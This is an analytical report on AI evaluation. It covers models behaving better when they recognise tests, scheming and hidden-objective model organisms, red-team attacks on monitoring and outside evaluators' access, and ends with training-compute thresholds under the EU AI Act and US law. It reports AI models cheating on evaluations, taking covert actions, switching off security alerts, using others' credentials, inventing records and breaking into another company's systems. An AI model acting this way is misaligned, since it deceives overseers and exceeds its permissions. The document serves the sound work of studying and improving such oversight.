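Some experiments support the common expectation that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%, but warns that a growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the result. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

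The blogger peralice found a similar effect in November 2026 by adding a sentence to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The same sentence had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

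OpenAI found the opposite in a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, also from November 2026. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models also mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the cases from real work.

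The models' behavior seems to have depended on what they guessed the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it was about ignoring malicious instructions hidden in their input, in which case a warning might look like something to disregard, they respected warnings only 22.8% of the time. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Even so, the study casts doubt on simple corrections, such as assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its score.

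### One doubt, two kinds of harm

A regulator needs to know whether a model's test score predicts its behaviour after release. If the model behaved differently because it was being tested, the regulator may approve a dangerous product or, as in the case OpenAI found, restrict a fairly safe one. An alignment researcher changes how a model is trained and reruns the test to see whether the change worked. If the new training mainly taught the model to recognise tests, the score can improve just as much as if the training had removed the fault, and the researcher will go on developing a method that doesn't work.

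The Mythos 5 incident led to a dispute of this kind. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it is training, Anthropic should keep doing what it did and governments have less to worry about, but neither conclusion follows if it is awareness.

In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Companies still use such results while admitting this weakness. As one step in assessing the danger from its models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. The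 report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The company plans to maintain separate lines of argument alongside its tests, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

cheema makes a fair complaint about the later system card for Mythos 5.2: Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs, but gives little or no estimate of how far it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that always recognised tests and behaved identically anyway would be easy to evaluate. For both audiences, the size of the change in behaviour is the more useful number.

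### Looking beyond the test

The bound fails when tests differ from real use, so one remedy is to take the runs from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company monitors its own staff's work with its models, which has revealed faults that no one had written a test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and the agent took this to cover security alerts and switched them off. A count of such cases gives direct evidence of real behaviour, but only for the kind of work that OpenAI's researchers do, and only if the monitors notice the fault. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and some would do too much damage to wait for.

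OpenAI tests a new model by replaying real conversations, using another model to simulate the tools. This avoids invented tasks, but a mistake in the simulated output can still reveal to the new model that the situation is artificial.

The company's third method is to give AI agents a large amount of compute and have them search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and models inventing replacement records without telling the user. The search can prove that a fault exists and give alignment researchers something specific to fix. It can't measure how often the fault occurs in use, because the agents choose the situations most likely to cause trouble instead of a random sample of those the model will meet. For the same reason, the 3/n formula doesn't apply if the agents find nothing.

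### Planting a flaw to check the test

A clean result is more informative if the test is known to catch the flaw when it is there. Researchers can check this by running the test on a model organism, a model they have deliberately given a flaw. The term comes from biology, where scientists study a disease in mice or flies before they study it in people.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

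Experiments like this estimate how often a test catches the planted flaw, and the formula for clean runs can also be used to bound the miss rate. If a test catches ten out of ten model organisms, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 26%. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has the same flaw, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 3%, assuming the test misses 26% of flawed models and never raises a false alarm. If the test never catches the flaw, the estimate should stay at 10%.

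Researchers can also use a planted flaw to tell when a repair is only partial. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". The Decoder reports that training against deception suppressed the goal, but that adversarial prompts brought it back. Because the researchers had planted the goal, they knew what to look for. If the flaw had arisen naturally, they might have mistaken the first improvement for a complete repair.

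Planting sabotage in research also tests whether reviewers can catch it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports an experiment in which a red team could interfere at any stage of a project, from design to write-up, and auditors often had trouble finding the sabotage. This somewhat weakens the AISI result, which also relied on people reading transcripts.

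However many model organisms researchers build, detecting planted flaws is limited evidence that a test will detect other flaws, because researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, using training methods they know. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may be more diffuse, or the model that has it may better understand how testers work. A high detection rate for planted flaws justifies confidence about flaws of the same kind, but how far that confidence extends to other kinds is a matter of judgement. Detecting planted flaws is still a sensible minimum requirement for a regulator to set, because a test that misses a flaw its own designers planted should carry little weight in a decision to release a model.

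### Whether safety scores measure safety

Even a test that models can't recognise may measure something other than alignment. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, is named after the practice of presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. It combined dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests into one measure of general capability, then compared that measure with their scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores tended strongly to rise with capability, including those on some well-known tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. Others, such as scores on tests of social bias, had little connection with it.

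The correlated benchmarks still have some use, because a model that gives fewer false answers is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But if scores rise with every larger model anyway, a company can't cite them as proof that its safety research is working, and a government that funds safety research to raise them may be paying for gains that would have happened without the funding. The paper proposed that safety researchers focus on goals they can separate from general capability.

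The benchmarks in that study mostly consisted of questions, while newer alignment evaluations record what agents do, and some of these look easier to separate from capability. In July 2026 AISI reported on cheating in its hacking tests, in which it had run five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, but the stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI thought that training and alignment explained the differences between models better than ability did. Five models are too few to settle whether cheating depends on ability. The rates are also lower bounds, because AISI warned that its automated monitor could still miss some cheating, even though it had checked the monitor against cases that staff had found by hand.

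Evaluation awareness could again make alignment scores rise with capability. Newer and more capable models are better at recognising tests, so if they behave better when they recognise one, their scores will rise even when their conduct in real use stays the same. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real programming work offers some reassurance. The test misestimated how often each of the six models respected warnings in real use, but the models that scored better on it also tended to respect them more often.

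## What outside evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI could compare its tests with real programming work because it had records of that work. An outside evaluator sees only what a company agrees to share, and that determines which of the company's claims the evaluator can check.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator sends a model questions and reads its answers. That can be enough to prove a fault but rarely to rule one out. When researchers planted a hidden objective in a model, the only team that missed it was the one with this level of access.

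Some companies also share part of a model's inner workings. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. With a series of checkpoints, an evaluator can find out when a fault appeared and what the developer was rewarding at the time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. Evaluators can look in this reasoning for signs that a model failed a task on purpose or suspected it was being tested.

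An evaluator with the full weights can train the model further, for example to remove its refusals, and study it with interpretability tools. Without these tools, nobody could check Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of recognising when it was being tested.

Other claims are about the company, such as that its monitors would catch a misbehaving model or that it follows its own safety policy. To check these, an evaluator needs access to internal systems, records and staff. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in March 2026. In a second exercise, at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found new weaknesses.

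An evaluator can have one kind of access without the others. METR's staff at Anthropic can read internal documents and talk to employees, but may not see the models' architecture.

### Why companies hold back

Every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it treated both incidents as near misses. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a successful break-in could expose the secrets of several competitors at once.

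Privacy also limits what evaluators may see. Customers' conversations are some of the best evidence of how a model behaves in real use, but customers did not share them with an evaluator, and Anthropic withholds customer data from METR.

Trade secrets cause the most trouble, because the facts a competitor would most like to know are often the ones an evaluator needs. An evaluator who wants to know why a company's models are improving faster has to ask about its training methods and compute. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor, may let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, but they don't help the evaluator publish a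 conclusion that depends on a trade secret.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent assessment.

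Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is alone in the top tier, which is for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about a few subjects.

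OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
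| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, with redactions |
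| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; selected models, the evaluations, their results and some researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Researchers who study the models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

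OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but it may withhold data because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

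Under Apollo's rule on conversations, if an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff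 not on the approved list.

Limits on scope seem to matter more methodologically than limits on publication. Readers can see that a passage is missing from a report, but they may never learn that evaluators weren't allowed to ask a question. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI but got only a single training run, though OpenAI did acknowledge this in a footnote. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's arrangement with Anthropic does extend to the company's practices.

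### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate came from an earlier project, which Anthropic describes as separate from the embedded team. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If AI systems greatly speed up the work on their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

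METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. According to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic gave them data on training and on the compute it used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses and forecasts, and interviews with employees.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the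 project settled on a rough figure of two, and only for well-specified tasks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain and thought other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the rate has doubled and the 80% is right, then on a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. People still ran the research, with AI mostly assisting them, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

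Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

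The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and further automation could add to them. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

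Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

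### What a reader can conclude without the evidence

Readers have good reason to believe that progress on the index sped up. METR published the estimate and its interval, and even the lower end is well above the old rate. But outsiders can't reproduce the result. thezvi concedes that, with the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. The case for continuing acceleration relies on internal models that outsiders can't test.

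The cause is less certain, because the reader has to trust METR's interpretation of interviews and hidden data. The outlook for the next year is the least certain, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and METR itself had doubts about it.

McCandlish's agreement with many of METR's conclusions adds little support for them, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to dispute the finding that progress is fast. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may appeal to investors. Its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and fast progress supports that call.

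Despite the redactions, METR's access allowed one check that gives outside readers useful information about how Anthropic words its public reports. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) describes the private version, which METR read, in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

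A more general argument against relying on an evaluator's verdict comes from *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra (2026) writes there that the science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" company claims is premature. A financial auditor can give an opinion in a few lines because accountants broadly agree on the rules. AI evaluators have no agreed rules, and METR's own team disagreed about what the evidence at Anthropic meant. If Anthropic won't publish that evidence, it could show the evidence to a second team independent of METR. Agreement between the two teams would be more useful to the public than either verdict alone.

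### Evaluators and bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators place resident examiners. The comparison works for access, but less well for independence. A regulator appoints the examiners and a bank cannot dismiss them over findings it dislikes, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, since it is voluntary.

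Payment is not the main difference. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded mostly by fees from those banks. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence, among other things, and rules out owning shares in the company. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more delicate because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined.

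Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but their regulator can still order a bank to change its conduct. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Its influence comes from what it publishes, so a redaction reduces METR's influence more than secrecy reduces an examiner's.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

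METR's record at Anthropic is evidence against the worry that evaluators will go easy on companies they depend on for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

That is only one evaluator at one company, and a company can limit a critic without punishing them, by agreeing only to a narrower project next time. It can also make its own staff cautious. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi points out that they may discourage others from talking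 to assessors.

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that no public body has the same access, so the realistic alternative to a dependent evaluator is no evaluator. This seems true of government institutes so far. The UK's AISI has tested several models before release, but it could not see GPT-5's full reasoning in its sabotage study, and it has not announced access like METR's at Anthropic, which included desks and internal tools. Public bodies also rely on METR's expertise. METR is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

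The reply is weaker as a defence of letting companies choose their evaluators. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access, which can include source code. Companies that refuse risk a fine. The Commission could therefore appoint people with METR's skills on terms much closer to those of a bank examiner. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, and METR's most important evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released.

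## How training compute is counted and used in law

The European Commission can demand documents from an AI developer, but the strictest duties under the AI Act apply only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. This classification depends mainly on how much computation was used to train the model.

Sorting models by training compute has two advantages over sorting them by how dangerous they are. A developer has to reserve chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use, whereas testers can't measure a model's abilities until it is finished. A test score can also be too low because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model failed on purpose, and neither changes the compute total.

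*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives further reasons. Outsiders can check a compute figure without seeing code or weights, because a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long. Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. The study estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can restrict access to chips much more easily than access to data or algorithms.

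Training compute also tracks a model's ability, though imperfectly. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, Meta trained a series of small models with at most 10^22 FLOP each. It used these and its older Llama 2 models to predict the full model's score on a set of science questions. The full model would use several thousand times as much compute as the largest of the small ones, yet the prediction was only slightly too low, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This is good evidence that more compute makes a better model when a developer keeps its methods much the same. The relationship is looser across developers whose methods differ, and a law has to apply one number to all of them.

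### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

Developers estimate training compute in two ways. The parameter-based estimate uses the size of the model and its training data:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute in FLOP, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (here, the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so N should include only the weights in use.

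Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total.

The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Meta used up to 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Its model card, a summary it published with the model, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B version, or about 78 days with every chip running. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used. On the full cluster, Meta achieved about 400 trillion per chip, which is roughly 40% of the peak. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 gives 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds, so the estimate is

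(1.11 × 10^11) × (4.0 × 10^14) ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based estimate is about 17% higher than the parameter-based one, and each method accounts for part of the gap. The chip-hours include time when the chips did no useful training. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them due to hardware faults, but says that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to effective training. Taking 90% of the hardware-based estimate gives 4.0 × 10^25.

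The parameter-based estimate is slightly too low because the 6ND formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer. When Erben and colleagues included it, their count for Llama rose to 4.06 × 10^25. With both corrections, the estimates almost agree.

Llama's legal position is the same under either figure, because both are far above 10^25. The gap matters for a model near the threshold. If the 6ND formula gave 9 × 10^24, a hardware-based estimate 17% higher would put the model over 10^25.

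Mistakes in the inputs can matter more than the choice of method. The H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit peak, so using that figure for a 16-bit training run would double the compute estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic would therefore reach the threshold in half the chip time needed with 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation.

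The guidelines let developers choose their method, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Developers must also document their assumptions.

### What "cumulative" compute covers

The AI Act's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training, but Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, more specialised sets of examples. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training data written by a model) that is not publicly accessible.

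Developers must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data they discard. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. This can be a large share of the total. Generating a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, so a developer that keeps one sample in ten uses about 20N operations for each token it keeps. Training a model of the same size on that token takes only 6N.

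The guidelines exclude several other kinds of compute:

- tests of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- experiments that contribute only lessons for the developer's staff;
- the training of separate models that score the main model's answers;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation.

Erben and colleagues proposed a different rule, which would count only computation that updates the model's weights or produces material specific to the model in its current state. Synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models would not count. They had a practical reason, since one well-known dataset contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. But the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, so the Commission could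 not easily leave it out. The Commission's exception for public data solves part of the practical problem.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider under the Act, responsible for the modified model, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk.

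The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. For a very large model such as Llama, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit of one third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Oddly, a company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama without becoming its provider, but would have to notify the Commission if it used the same amount to train a new model.

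Few companies will come near the limit. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They also describe Tülu 405B, a version of Llama that the research institute AllenAI trained further. One stage of that training used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Modifications that use little compute can thus change what a model does. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

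### Thresholds in the EU and the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its training compute threshold at ten times the EU's, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | In force |
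| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well below the American thresholds of 10^26. At the speed Meta achieved, its cluster would pass the EU threshold after about 18 days of uninterrupted training and the American ones after almost six months.

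The 2023 order also covered data-centre computing clusters with very fast networking and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first to install that many in one place, in July 2024. President Trump's administration revoked the order six months later.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Because developers plan their chip use in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

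Passing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is much less capable than the most advanced ones, but must supply evidence such as test results. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model harmless, because it treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's abilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

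### Whether the EU should raise its threshold

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator would lack the staff to examine them all. Their forecasts for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000 models above the threshold. They preferred to use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

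Raising the threshold once would not achieve that for long. The study reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, training compute would catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. The study therefore also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year. The Act allows the Commission to change it, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that it was still 10^25 in September 2026.

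Whether the Commission should raise the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the Commission wants to examine the leading models, the threshold has to rise as those models grow. If it wants to examine every model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the threshold should fall over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and choose to focus on the leading models, largely because the regulator's capacity is limited.

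That seems reasonable for full evaluations, which are expensive. It is a weaker reason to exempt smaller developers from notifying the Commission, since a notification costs little and lets the Commission know which models exist. A regulator could require notification at 10^25 FLOP and examine only the largest models in detail.

The study also recommended dual reporting, in which developers submit both a parameter-based and a hardware-based estimate. The regulator would take the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. For Llama, the geometric mean of 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 is 4.1 × 10^25, very close to the detailed count.

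Dual reporting would also make it harder to lie, because a developer would have to falsify two sets of figures consistently. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study suggests treating only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Dual reporting would catch gross understatement but miss a developer that understated both figures by 30% to stay below the line. An inspector would need evidence that the developer did not supply to catch that. The Commission's guidelines do not require dual reporting.

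### Where compute and ability come apart

The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers can make a model more capable without using more training compute, most generally through better algorithms. Erben and colleagues describe research on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by adding about 2% to its training compute. The extra training was specialised, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects. Even so, a threshold fixed at 10^25 will leave out increasingly capable models.

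Gains of this kind may now be driving much of the progress at the leading companies. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so a regulator who watched only compute would have missed it.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count and interpret. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer's software rewards the better ones. Making the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained by having it play the board game Go against itself, is an extreme example. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Applying the 6ND formula only to the learning step would miss more than 99% of that total. A hardware-based estimate includes both steps, as long as the developer counts all the chips involved.

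Even a correct count is a poor measure of how much ability the compute produced. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, and Erben and colleagues judge that the model's reasoning improved out of proportion to that share. They warn that this is a single example. If it is typical, two models with equal totals could differ greatly in ability because their developers divided the compute differently between pre-training and later training.

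Distillation lets a small model benefit from compute that the law does not count towards its total. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, then uses another 5 × 10^24 to generate outputs from it and train a smaller model on them. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, though much of its ability comes from the parent. The developer still has duties for the parent if it puts that model on the EU market. The Commission's exclusion is defensible because nobody knows how to determine what fraction of the parent's compute the smaller model has inherited, but it leaves a large gap.

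Using more compute when a model runs can also make up for using less in training. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that does this. Those figures are illustrative, but in AISI's experiment with token budgets, the same models completed much longer hacking tasks when they could use more tokens. Ansari found that neither the EU threshold nor the 2023 US order covered compute used in this way.

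Some developers may also split their training across many small sites, which doesn't change the total compute but makes it harder for outsiders to notice.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded from weaknesses like these that compute thresholds are a poor way to govern AI. Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. This answer is good in law but weaker in practice, because the Commission needs evidence of what a model can do before designating it. A developer below the threshold has no duty to carry out the evaluations that would provide that evidence, so outside testers would have to notice the model first.

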